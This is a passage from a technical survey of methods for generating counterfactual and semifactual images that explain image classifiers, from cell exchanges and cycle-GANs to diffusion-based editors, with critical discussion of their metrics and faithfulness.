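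*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) later treated both kinds of map as cases of one formula and extended them to three or more classes by multiplying by additional maps.

Changing an ambiguous region can still change the label, because the map covers only the two classes in the pair. Deleting the toy stroke, for example, produced a third label. A semifactual must keep the original label, so an ambiguous region is not necessarily a good starting point for one.

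### Exchanging cells between two pictures

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, carry out an exchange and classify the result. They split the network into a feature extractor f, which turns a picture into a grid of cells, and decision layers g, which turn the grid into class probabilities. Given a query I and a picture I′ that the network assigns to the contrast class, they build an altered grid:

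f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

The list a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix P rearranges the cells of I′, so a replacement can come from anywhere in that picture. The sign ∘ multiplies all the activations in each cell by that cell's entry in a. The aim is to find the a with the fewest 1s, and a matching P, for which g predicts the contrast class.

A grid of 2 × 2 cells allows 16 single exchanges, because each of the query's four cells can receive any of the other picture's four cells. It allows 72 sets of two exchanges, because there are 6 pairs of query cells and 12 ways to fill each pair. For k exchanges on a grid of n cells, the number is C(n, k)² × k!, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of n.

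| Grid | One exchange | Two exchanges | Three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 × 4 (used for digits) | 256 | 28,800 | 1,881,600 |
| 7 × 7 (used for birds) | 2,401 | 2,765,952 | 2,036,662,656 |

There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose five exchanges on the 7 × 7 grid, so Goyal and colleagues search greedily. They try each possible exchange on its own, keep the one that gives the contrast class the highest probability, and repeat from the altered grid until the label changes. Five rounds on the bird grid take about 12,000 runs of the decision layers. This search may miss the smallest set of exchanges that changes the label, because two exchanges can be effective together even if neither is the best one alone.

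They also tried using gradient descent instead of testing every pair of cells. This version, the continuous relaxation, spreads a total weight of 1 over the query's cells rather than choosing one outright. For each query cell, it also spreads a total weight of 1 over the cells of the other picture. The altered grid is then a blend, and gradients show how to shift the weights to make the contrast class more probable. A penalty on widely spread weights pushes the blend towards a single exchange. On the bird photographs, this gave the same answer as testing every pair in 79.98% of cases, and the contrast class reached on average 92% of the best possible probability.

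MNIST digits needed 2.67 exchanges on average. In one case, the search moved the left stroke of a 4 into an empty part of the query. Unlike filling digits with black, an exchange can therefore show that a missing feature matters. Birds needed 7.4 exchanges when the contrast class was random and 5.3 when it was a species with similar attributes.

The best exchange depended more on the contrast class than on the photograph. The search picked the same query cell for it 78% of the time when given a different photograph of the same contrast class, but only 42% of the time when given a different contrast class. This would be expected if the cells mark features that are unique relative to a particular class.

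The method can also help explain errors. The network labelled one red-winged blackbird a bronzed cowbird, and the red spot on the bird's wing was hard to see. With "red-winged blackbird" as the contrast class, the search copied in a red spot from another photograph. In their recolouring experiment, Tariq and colleagues also found that this spot matters, though in a different network.

Wang and Vasconcelos compared SCOUT with the greedy search on the bird photographs. They counted a marked part as correct if annotators had described it differently enough for the two species. With VGG-16 and contrast classes predicted by a weaker network, 64% of the parts SCOUT marked were correct, against 56% for the search. With random contrast classes, the figures were 84% and 76%. These are hard to interpret because 80% of all combinations of a part and two species counted as distinguishing, so a part picked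 at random should be correct about 80% of the time. The test also measures agreement with the annotations, which may differ from what the network uses.

Wang and Vasconcelos report that SCOUT was more than 1,000 times faster than the search on VGG-16 and about 70 times faster on ResNet-50. The difference was larger on VGG-16 partly because they used a finer grid of 14 × 14 cells, which gives the search 38,416 single exchanges to try in each round.

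### Keeping like parts together

The exchange formula does not require the two cells to show the same body part. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, one bird's long legs replaced the other bird's head. Across all exchanges, the two cells showed the same annotated body part only 20% of the time.

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the problem. Suppose the decision layers only average the cells and then compute weighted sums. Let a cell's contribution be what it adds to the contrast class's score minus what it adds to the original class's score. One exchange then raises the contrast class's lead by

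(contribution of the incoming cell − contribution of the outgoing cell) / number of cells.

The best exchange removes the strongest evidence for the original class and adds the strongest evidence for the contrast class, even when the two are different parts of the object. If the strongest evidence is a wing in one bird and a beak in the other, the search replaces the wing with the beak, which doesn't show how the two species' wings differ.

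Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a term that favours exchanges between similar parts. A separate network describes each cell with a list of numbers, u for the query and u′ for the other picture. The similarity of query cell i and replacement cell j is

S(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₘ exp(uᵢ · u′ₘ / τ),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the replacement cells. A smaller τ gives the best matches a larger share. The search then picks the exchange that

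maximises log(probability of the contrast class) + λ log S(i, j).

Vandenhende and colleagues use τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. As an illustration, suppose a query cell shows a beak, and its dot product is 0.9 with a beak in the other picture and 0.5 with a wing. S is then e⁴, or about 55, times higher for the beak. The search would select the wing only if the wing made the contrast class about five times as probable as the beak does, since e^(0.4 × 4) ≈ 4.95.

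The separate network has to recognise parts regardless of species. The bird classifier does this badly because it is trained to distinguish one kind of beak from another. Exchanges matched the same part 10.1% of the time with the classifier's own features as u, and 22.0% of the time with features from a network trained on unlabelled photographs. Features from a detector trained on annotated body parts did only slightly better, at 22.2%.

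Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search take cells from several photographs of the contrast class, since the bird in any one photograph may be facing the wrong way or have its wing hidden. To save time, they compute the similarities first and try only the most similar 10% of pairs. The table shows the effect of each change for VGG-16 on the bird photographs.

| Search | Cells near an annotated part | Same part in both birds | Exchanges needed | Seconds |
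|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original greedy search | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With the similarity term | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several photographs | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, most similar 10% only | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The full method needs fewer exchanges than the original search, but only because it has more photographs to choose from. The similarity term alone raises the number of exchanges from 5.5 to 6.8, because it rules out some of those that affect the network most. Requiring both cells to belong to the same group of similar cells, instead of favouring similar ones, raises it to 9.3. On photographs of dogs, the full method matched parts more often than the original search (16.4% against 3.7%) but needed slightly more exchanges (6.6 against 6.3).

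Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations remain faithful because the separate network never affects how the classifier labels the altered grid. Each exchange does affect the classifier as they report. But if the classifier responds most strongly when a beak replaces a wing, the similarity term tends to hide that fact about the classifier.

A match rate of 35.3% also understates how often the exchanged regions correspond. Annotators marked each part with a single point near its centre, so a cell that shows part of the wing but not the marked point counts as a mismatch. The remaining failures that Vandenhende and colleagues examined involved birds that looked unusual or photographs in which the relevant part was outside the frame.

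The boxes drawn on the photographs make the method look more precise than it is. If a 224 × 224 picture is divided evenly, each VGG-16 cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, but the cell's activations depend on a square 212 pixels wide. An exchange that appears to replace a beak therefore also brings in information from most of the other photograph.

Even a well-placed box doesn't show whether the colour or the pattern of a wing made the difference. Vandenhende and colleagues addressed this by expressing each class's weights as a combination of the weights for annotated attributes, such as "striped wing". Their top-ranked attribute separated the two species, according to the annotations, in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% using the original search's regions and 46.7% using SCOUT's.

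### Checking a region by transplanting it

These searches exchange activations, so the classifier never receives an altered picture. Pasting pixels from one photograph into another often looks wrong because the two birds rarely have the same pose. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by generating the other picture. They use a cycle-GAN, a pair of generators that learn to translate pictures of one class into another and back without matched examples. The translated picture usually has the same pose, lighting and background as the original. They keep it only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8.

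The two pictures may still differ in ways the classifier ignores. Eckstein and colleagues therefore adapt standard attribution methods to the pair. The simplest version multiplies the difference between the two pictures at each pixel by the gradient of the new class's output, and takes the absolute value. They keep the pixels above a threshold as a mask, copy that region of the real picture into the translated one, and classify the hybrid. The result is

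mask score = probability of the original class for the hybrid − its probability for the translated picture.

A high mask score shows that the region is enough to restore the original class when everything else comes from the translated picture.

The DAC score, used to compare attribution methods, is the area under the curve of mask score against mask size. The area is 0.5 if the mask score rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the mask grows to cover the whole picture, and 0.9 if the mask score jumps from 0 to 1 when the mask covers a tenth of the picture. The table gives the best DAC scores on four datasets.

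| Dataset | Best map using the pair | Best ordinary map | Plain pixel difference | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Even or odd number of triangles | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The missing-shape dataset shows why the pair helps. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, normally compares a picture with a black image, and here it scored 0.48, no better than a random map. When the translated picture replaced the black image, it scored 0.91. A black image contains none of the shapes, so comparing the query with it gives little information about the missing one.

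On three of the datasets, subtracting one picture from the other worked almost as well as the best map, so most of the success there was due to the cycle-GAN. The exception was the synapse dataset, which contains electron microscope images of fruit fly brains. The network predicts which of six neurotransmitters each synapse releases, which human experts cannot do from the images. In one pair, the method marked a subtle change of brightness in the gap between two nerve cells. This might give biologists something to investigate, but Eckstein and colleagues caution that the method can identify only correlations between features and labels, not causes.

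The method needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, or 19,900 cycle-GANs for 200 bird species. It explains only pictures that the cycle-GAN translates successfully, and the cycle-GAN may never produce some of the features that separate two classes. Eckstein and colleagues also expect translation to fail between classes as different as a mouse and a tree.

### Building a counterfactual from another patient's scan

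*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a preprint from September 2026, describes a method that needs no generator. It starts from a scan that a classifier labels healthy and looks for a small change that makes the label "diseased". The change is made with sets of pixels found by Kelly and Chockler's tool ReX, which are either sufficient for the classifier's label or larger "complete" sets that are also necessary for it.

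1. Run ReX in advance on the training images that the classifier labels diseased, and store the resulting sets of pixels.
2. Find the diseased image closest to the query in L2 distance, and list the different pixel values in its stored set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the query, centred where that set lies in the diseased image. A clinician can choose another place.
4. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and classify the result.
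5. If the label is still "healthy", move the pixels further, up to a fixed distance from the query. If that fails, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered patch.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled, correctly or not, as healthy or benign. They counted a result as a success if the label changed and the new picture stayed within a given distance of the query. One of their distance measures, LPIPS, compares network activations and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. With complete sets, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48.

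At small distances, the new method did better than a GAN, a diffusion model, and pasting the stored region into the query. The GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but every result was further from its original, in both L1 and L2 distance, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. For skin pictures, all three alternatives succeeded more often than the new method once larger changes were allowed, though pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion. The test favours a method designed to make small changes, since the generative models are also designed to produce realistic pictures.

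The method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so it loses the shape and texture of the diseased region. It isn't meant to draw a realistic tumour. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter for auditing a classifier, because the classifier has a fault if it outputs "tumour" after a small change that no doctor would call a tumour. The argument is fair, but it brings back the problem of adversarial examples. A patch can change the label because the classifier treats it as similar to diseased tissue or because the classifier is fragile at that spot. Filling the same rectangle with arbitrary values would help distinguish these causes, but the comparison did not include this test.

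The rectangle's default position is another weakness, because it comes from a different patient's scan and may not cover anything of interest in the query. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased images. In one scan, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a small edit changed its output to "tumour". Clinicians might find it useful to know how close the classifier was to the correct output, but the researchers have not yet tested the method with them.

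## Generating counterfactual images

A patch of pixels copied into a medical image can change the classifier's label without looking like disease. To avoid this, generative models generate the whole edited image, or only the edited part, so that it resembles real images. The classifier's scores guide the generation towards the contrast class.

### Searching the latent space

A generator G turns a latent code z, a fairly short list of numbers, into a picture. Editing a real picture requires a code that reproduces it. An autoencoder's encoder computes this code directly. Many GANs have no encoder, so researchers train one afterwards or search for the code whose picture best matches the real one.

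The first methods of this kind kept the formula of Wachter and colleagues but searched over codes instead of pixels. For a query x, a classifier f and a desired output y′, they look for the code z that

minimises loss(f(G(z)), y′) + λ × distance(G(z), x).

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, object that there is no good rule for choosing λ. They add that pixel distance penalises some simple changes heavily, since brighter lighting alters every pixel. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, drops the distance term:

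1. Encode the query to get its code z.
2. Generate the picture G(z) and classify it.
3. If the score for the contrast class has reached the target value, stop and return the picture.
4. Otherwise, replace z with z + η∇f(G(z)) and go back to step 2.

Here the gradient ∇f(G(z)) is with respect to the numbers in the code, and η sets the step size. This is an adversarial attack on the code instead of the pixels. The result stays close to the query only because the search starts there and stops as soon as the score is high enough, so Goldwasser and Hooker suggest limiting the number of steps.

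The toy 7 shows how the search works. Suppose the training pictures contain only 7s without feet and 1s with feet, and the generator has a single latent number t. It draws a full stroke, a bar of strength 0.9 × (1 − t) and a foot of strength t. At t = 0 it reproduces the query, and at t = 1 it draws a 1 with a full foot. The 7's lead over the 1 is

4b − 2f − 1 = 2.6 − 5.6t.

Each step with η = 0.02 raises t by 0.02 × 5.6 = 0.112. After four steps the 7 still leads by 0.09. After the fifth, t is 0.56 and the classifier predicts 1. The resulting picture has a bar at 0.40 and a foot at 0.56, because this generator cannot fade the bar without adding a foot. The nearest counterfactual in L1 distance only fades the bar.

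On MNIST, Goldwasser and Hooker used an autoencoder with 64 latent dimensions and a small classifier that was 97% accurate. The classifier mistook one 6 for a 0, and the search corrected the label by lengthening the stroke at the top left. The search also turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong. Each step of the search produces an image, so a user can watch the digit change.

However, the encoder and generator reproduce the query only approximately, so some differences between the query and the counterfactual come from reconstruction error. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstructed query instead would show only the changes that the search made.

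### Guiding a diffusion model

Most diffusion models have a latent space as large as the image, so there is no short code to search. Researchers instead add noise to the query image and use the classifier to guide the model as it removes the noise. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, DVCE, for ImageNet classifiers.

DVCE first adds noise to the query x:

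noisy picture = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise.

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 200 steps. When a is 0.25, for example, the query has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. Starting from pure noise would lose the query altogether, so DVCE starts halfway, at step 100. Much of the layout survives there, but the model has to redraw the fine detail. Each denoising step then works as follows:

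1. The diffusion model predicts the noise, and subtracting this prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture. The classifier needs this estimate because its training did not include noisy pictures.
2. One gradient gives the direction that most increases the log probability of the contrast class. Another gives the direction that most increases the L1 distance from the query.
3. DVCE scales both directions to length 1 and combines them as 0.1 × class direction − 0.15 × distance direction.
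4. The model removes a little noise as usual, but shifts the result along the combined direction.

The scaling lets the same two weights, 0.1 and 0.15, work for different pictures and classifiers. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new weights for each picture.

This procedure still fails for ordinary classifiers. When Augustin and colleagues applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern photograph classifier without adversarial training, the label changed but the images hardly did. The gradient had produced something like an adversarial example despite the denoising.

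DVCE therefore takes a second gradient from an adversarially robust classifier. Let v be the direction that increases the contrast class's log probability fastest for the classifier under study, and w the corresponding direction for the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, DVCE uses w. Otherwise it moves w to the edge of a 30-degree cone around v, which gives the direction

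u = 0.87 × v + 0.5 × (the part of w at right angles to v),

with v and the right-angled part each scaled to length 1. The numbers are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. A very small step along u raises the log probability 87% as fast as a step along v. Each step therefore still pushes towards the contrast class according to the classifier under study, but the robust classifier has a large influence on how the picture changes.

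With this projection, DVCE produced visible changes for a Swin Transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, three accurate classifiers with different designs. It turned a chimpanzee into an orangutan while preserving the overall structure of the photograph. With a robust classifier, which needs no projection, it changed only the contents of a bowl, from mashed potato to guacamole or carbonara.

### Measuring the results

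The flip rate is the percentage of generated images that the classifier assigns the intended label. Some papers also report the average probability of the contrast class.

Researchers measure how close a counterfactual is to the original image using pixel distances such as L1 and L2, or by comparing network activations, as LPIPS does. A similar measure, S³, is higher when another network represents the two images more similarly. For faces, researchers also check whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person.

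The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares two collections of pictures, not two individual pictures. A separate network computes activations for every picture, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are in the averages of these activations and in how they vary. For a single activation, the formula is

FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)².

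If one collection has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has 2.5 and 1.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The full version also accounts for how activations vary together. A lower FID is better, but methods that change very little score well when edited pictures are compared with their own originals. A method that returned every query unchanged would score a perfect 0. Split FID reduces this problem by editing half of the pictures and comparing them with the unedited other half.

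Sparsity measures how few things change. For faces, the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) uses another classifier to count changes in features such as glasses or lipstick. COUT copies the changed pixels into the query, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the probabilities of the old and new classes. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if the first few pixels are enough to switch the classification.

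These measures often disagree, as Augustin and colleagues' comparison of three methods on a robust version of ResNet50 shows. The pixel search changes pixels directly while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the query, and it works only for robust classifiers. The last three rows come from a study in which 20 people rated the images.

| Measure | DVCE | Pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
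|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| Average probability of contrast class | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Change judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Picture judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Change judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, but people judged its pictures realistic most often. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call a picture realistic whether or not it showed the contrast class. DVCE did best on meaningful changes, though more than a third of its pictures failed that test. The comparison provides no evidence about the cone projection, because the classifier was already robust.

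FID scores from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers compute them on different sets of images. Augustin and colleagues divided the classes into two groups and compared only images edited from a class in one group to a class in the other. Other researchers compare edited images with the originals or with real images of the contrast class.

### Restricting the edit to a region

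A realistic counterfactual can still be hard to interpret if it changes too many things. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earlier method that turned a photograph of a jay into one of a bulbul. The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and the copyright caption, any of which could have changed the label.

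They therefore choose a region R in advance and allow only the pixels inside it to change. For the jay, one counterfactual changes only the head and another only the body. Either change is enough to make the classifier predict "bulbul", but this does not establish which part mattered most for the original label.

The RCSB method uses a generative model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Ordinary diffusion adds noise everywhere, but this model starts with only the chosen region corrupted, so the classifier always has the intact surroundings. Plain classifier guidance still worked badly, with an FID of 46.4 in a test on about 2,000 pictures where the region covered the whole animal. Giving the classifier an estimate of the finished picture at each step lowered the FID to 27.5. Smoothing and rescaling the gradients brought it to 20.2, and keeping some of the region's original content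 brought it to 16.1.

A user can draw the region by hand, or RCSB can select it automatically. To do this, RCSB computes an attribution for every pixel with integrated gradients, sums their magnitudes within small square cells, and keeps the cells with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image. In one photograph of a squirrel, selecting individual pixels gave a scattered region, while selecting 16 × 16-pixel cells gave the squirrel's head.

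The size of the region affects the scores. On zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), a region covering 20% of the picture gave a flip rate of 97.4% and an FID of 9.5. Enlarging the region to 30%, with the other settings unchanged, raised the flip rate to 99.7% and the FID to 13.0. Part of the FID increase may reflect the smaller area left untouched.

A fixed region can also be the wrong one. An edit that adds a smile may start at the mouth but then require changes to the cheeks. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the region at every denoising step. It builds on DiME, an early diffusion method that reran the denoising process at each step to get a clean image for the classifier. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this took around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. MaskDiME instead uses a one-step estimate of the clean image, as DVCE does.

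At each step, MaskDiME computes how strongly each pixel of the current estimate affects the classification loss. It keeps the top 10% of pixels, or 5% for smiles, and slightly enlarges the selected area. The next noisy picture is

M ∘ (guided denoising step) + (1 − M) ∘ (query with noise added),

where M is 1 inside the selected area and 0 outside it. A smaller mask, usually built from the strongest half of those pixels, limits which parts of the new estimate reach the classifier. The rest comes from the query.

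Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the masks by adding or removing smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Strong guidance without a mask always changed the label, but the FID was 15.94. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and the moving masks lowered it to 0.71 while still changing the label every time. MaskDiME was also more than 30 times faster than DiME.

They also tested it on higher-resolution faces, two collections of street scenes and three pairs of ImageNet classes. In the street scenes, the classifier chose between driving forward and slowing down, and some counterfactuals changed the colour of a traffic light. The table gives results for two of the ImageNet pairs. ACE, from Jeanneret and colleagues, makes an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it more realistic.

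| Method | Flip rate, zebra and sorrel | FID | COUT | Flip rate, Persian and Egyptian cat | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (L2 version) | 81.0% | 67.7 | −0.25 | 97.0% | 107.3 | 0.34 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | −0.21 | 98.5% | 46.6 | 0.60 |
| RCSB (10% region) | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.74 | 100% | 23.0 | 0.92 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 32.5 | 0.85 | 100% | 36.2 | 0.89 |

Both methods that restrict the region have much higher COUT scores than the unrestricted ones. RCSB has the best FID on both pairs, while MaskDiME changes more labels on the harder pair. DiME changes no labels on either pair. Guo and colleagues warn that gradients on ImageNet are noisy enough to put the mask in the wrong place.

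### Other generators from 2026

Several other methods from 2026 change how the generator works or how the classifier guides it.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise level fixed. A DVCE search can change the picture a lot early on, when it is noisy, but only a little near the end. FiRe instead adds moderate noise to the query and improves that noisy picture up to 15 times. After each change, a generator predicts the clean picture in one step, and the search stops once the contrast class has a probability of at least 0.85. Once an area is open to change, it stays open, so later steps can finish edits that earlier ones began.

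Every partial-noising method faces a trade-off in choosing the noise level. FiRe gives the noise a weight t and the query a weight of 1 − t. On smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution collection of faces, t = 0.2 gave a flip rate of only 87.3%, because the picture could not change enough. At t = 0.4, the flip rate was 99.9% and the FID was 1.98. At t = 0.8, the flip rate was the same, but the FID rose to 12.6.

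Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on CelebA, CelebA-HQ and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, FiRe removed pacemakers from the images. It produced 1,000 face counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. However, it needs a new generator for each collection, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four processors. The table compares the methods on smiles in CelebA.

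| Method | Flip rate | FID | MNAC | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| ACE (L1 version) | 97.6% | 1.27 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 2.24 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

FiRe changes the fewest attributes but has one of the lowest COUT scores. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low score to early stopping, which avoids pushing the image far past the classifier's decision boundary. Their tests on CelebA-HQ suggest that early stopping explains only a small part of it. Turning it off raised COUT from 0.62 to 0.66, whereas an earlier version without masks scored 0.88.

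*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) avoids training a generator for each dataset by searching the latent space of a large pretrained image generator, which allows images of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. A substitute classifier, trained to reproduce the original classifier's outputs while having smoother gradients, guides the search. To produce several different counterfactuals, the method blocks changes to areas that earlier ones altered. Zeid and Bender tested it on natural and medical images, including CelebA-HQ faces whose hair it changed to or from blond.

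*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to move pictures along a path from one class to another. It pairs each training picture x₀ with a similar picture x₁ from the contrast class, mixes them as (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁, and trains the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture, t and the two class labels. The loss also rewards movement towards the label that the classifier should give. The trained network then moves a new picture along its predicted directions in 40 small steps, without computing any classifier gradients. The method's flip rate was 99.6% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16% on CIFAR-10 for FastDiME, a faster version of DiME.

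Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, puts a concept bottleneck inside the diffusion model. To add a smile, a user sets the "smiling" concept to 1, and the model redraws only the areas most relevant to that concept. On CelebA, C-VCE changed pixels 31% less, measured by L1 distance, than a latent-space version of DVCE. Its flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9% against 99.8%.

### Whether the change comes from the classifier

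None of these scores measures faithfulness. In the toy example, suppose a second classifier gives the foot no weight, so the 7's lead over the 1 is 4b − 1. The same generator still adds a foot whenever it fades the bar. It reaches the boundary at t = 0.72, where the bar is at 0.25 and the foot at 0.72. Just beyond that point, the label changes, and the image resembles the training data and is as close to the query as this generator allows. The classifier ignores the foot, but a user would reasonably conclude that the foot helped change the label.

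The flip rate cannot detect this mistake, because it tests the whole edit at once. A generator that drew perfect examples of the contrast class would have a high flip rate with any accurate classifier, whatever features that classifier used. CounterFlow provides some evidence for this. When Sevellec and colleagues removed the classifier's term from the loss on CIFAR-10, 68.9% of the pictures still received the intended label. The classifier still had some influence, because its labels had sorted the training pictures into classes. But it was 94.8% accurate, so the true labels would have given nearly the same classes.

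CounterFlow's path raises the same concern. In most of the examples shown, the label changes early, and the remaining steps make the picture look more typical of the new class. Sevellec and colleagues consider this a strength because it makes the result more plausible, but most of the visible change may be unnecessary for explaining the classifier. Stopping as soon as the label changes, or restoring parts of the query one at a time, would remove some of the excess.

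A robust helper classifier is another possible source of the edit. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all class features would come from the classifier under study, but the cone projection brings in a second classifier that has learned the same classes. For the Swin Transformer, the original gradient alone produced hardly any visible change, so much of the visible change in the final image probably depends on the helper. They also observed that their three non-robust classifiers all seemed to rely on roofs and towers to distinguish a church from a stupa, a Buddhist monument. The classifiers may well rely on the same features, but they also shared a helper and a diffusion model, either of which could have made the images similar.

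The substitute classifier in SCE-LITE-HQ poses a similar problem. Two classifiers can give the same outputs on ordinary pictures while using different features. If the original relies on a fine texture and its smoother substitute relies on shape, the edit will change the shape. Checking the edited image with the original classifier confirms only that the original's label changes too.

Some methods also guide the generator with text. A prompt that names a zebra can produce stripes even if the classifier relies more on grassland. The stripes may be enough to change the label, but the prompt would have added them for any classifier.

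Region constraints help with part of this problem by guaranteeing that the change in label comes from inside the region. MaskDiME uses the classifier's gradients to choose that region. But what appears inside it still depends on the generator. If bulbuls' heads always differ from jays' in both crest and colour, the generator will tend to change both, even when the classifier uses only one.

Goldwasser and Hooker's answer is to attach numbers to the edit. They train a model for each labelled attribute, such as glasses or a smile, and compute

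attribution = (attribute score after the edit − score before) / range of possible scores.

Averaging these attributions over many pictures shows which attributes usually change along with the label. The average is useful for summarising hundreds of edits, but it measures what changed, not what the classifier used. For the toy classifier that ignores feet, the attribution at the boundary would be −0.65 for the bar and +0.72 for the foot. The foot would appear more important, although it has no effect on the classifier's output.

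*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) proposes CECAS, which uses causal reasoning to keep the edit from changing spurious features, meaning features that accompany a class without being part of it. This could prevent the generator from adding an irrelevant foot. But if a classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as the pen marks on chest X-rays, an edit that leaves the feature unchanged will not reveal this fault.

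C-VCE builds the classifier into the generator, so it needs no outside helper and lets users choose the concept to change. This approach suits new systems better than existing classifiers, because the concepts belong to the generator. The generator can also still follow correlations in its training data. Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to try to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. Only 1.3% of the resulting pictures counted as bearded, compared with 74.8% for the version of DVCE used for comparison, which added unnatural-looking beards. When used to make a face male, C-VCE removed make-up but kept long hair, because long-haired men appear in the data.

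Oueslati and colleagues present this restraint as being faithful to the data. But checking whether a beard classifier also depends on a person's sex requires pictures of women with beards, so a generator that cannot produce them cannot be used for this. The usual definition of plausibility therefore hinders an audit whenever two features nearly always occur together, which is when a classifier is most likely to confuse them.

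*V-CECE* (2025) generates counterfactuals without gradients or helper classifiers. It proposes edits to concepts people can name, and a pretrained diffusion editor makes them one by one until the classifier changes its answer. The number of edits indicates how much of the meaningful content has to change. Tests on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a large vision-language model revealed a gap between the models' behaviour and human reasoning. A long sequence of edits has more than one possible explanation, though. If a classifier still labels a picture "kitchen" after the oven and the sink have been removed, it may rely on something that was not on the list of concepts, or the editor may have left enough of the original scene to keep the label.

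## Generating semifactual images

A counterfactual search that changes an image step by step until its label switches produces semifactuals along the way. The simplest way to make a semifactual image is to keep the last one before the switch. That image lies near the decision boundary, but it may differ from the query image in uninformative ways. Other methods look for the largest change that keeps the label the same, or choose a real image from the training data.

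In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) estimated that there were perhaps fewer than 10 semifactual methods, compared with possibly more than 150 counterfactual ones. Of the eight semifactual methods they tested, only PIECE and class-to-class autoencoders were originally developed for images.

### PIECE

Kenny and Keane released PIECE in 2020 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2021. It makes both counterfactual and semifactual images, and they describe it as the first work on semifactuals in deep learning. The idea comes from research on how people imagine alternatives. People who hear that a man died in a crash on an unusual route home tend to say he might have lived if he had taken his normal route, undoing the exceptional part of the story. PIECE similarly undoes what is exceptional in a network's activations.

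It needs the classifier, its training images and a GAN trained on the same images:

1. Search for a latent code whose generated image matches the query, both in its pixels and in the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer.
2. Choose the contrast class. If the classifier got the query wrong, this is the correct class. If the classifier got it right, push the prediction away from the current class and take the first other class that appears.
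3. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, model which activations are common in the contrast class.
4. Mark an activation of the query as exceptional if its probability in that class is below 0.05.
5. Replace exceptional activations with the values expected in the contrast class, starting with the least probable. Skip any replacement that would lower the contrast class's score.
6. Search for a latent code whose generated image produces the altered activations, and show that image.

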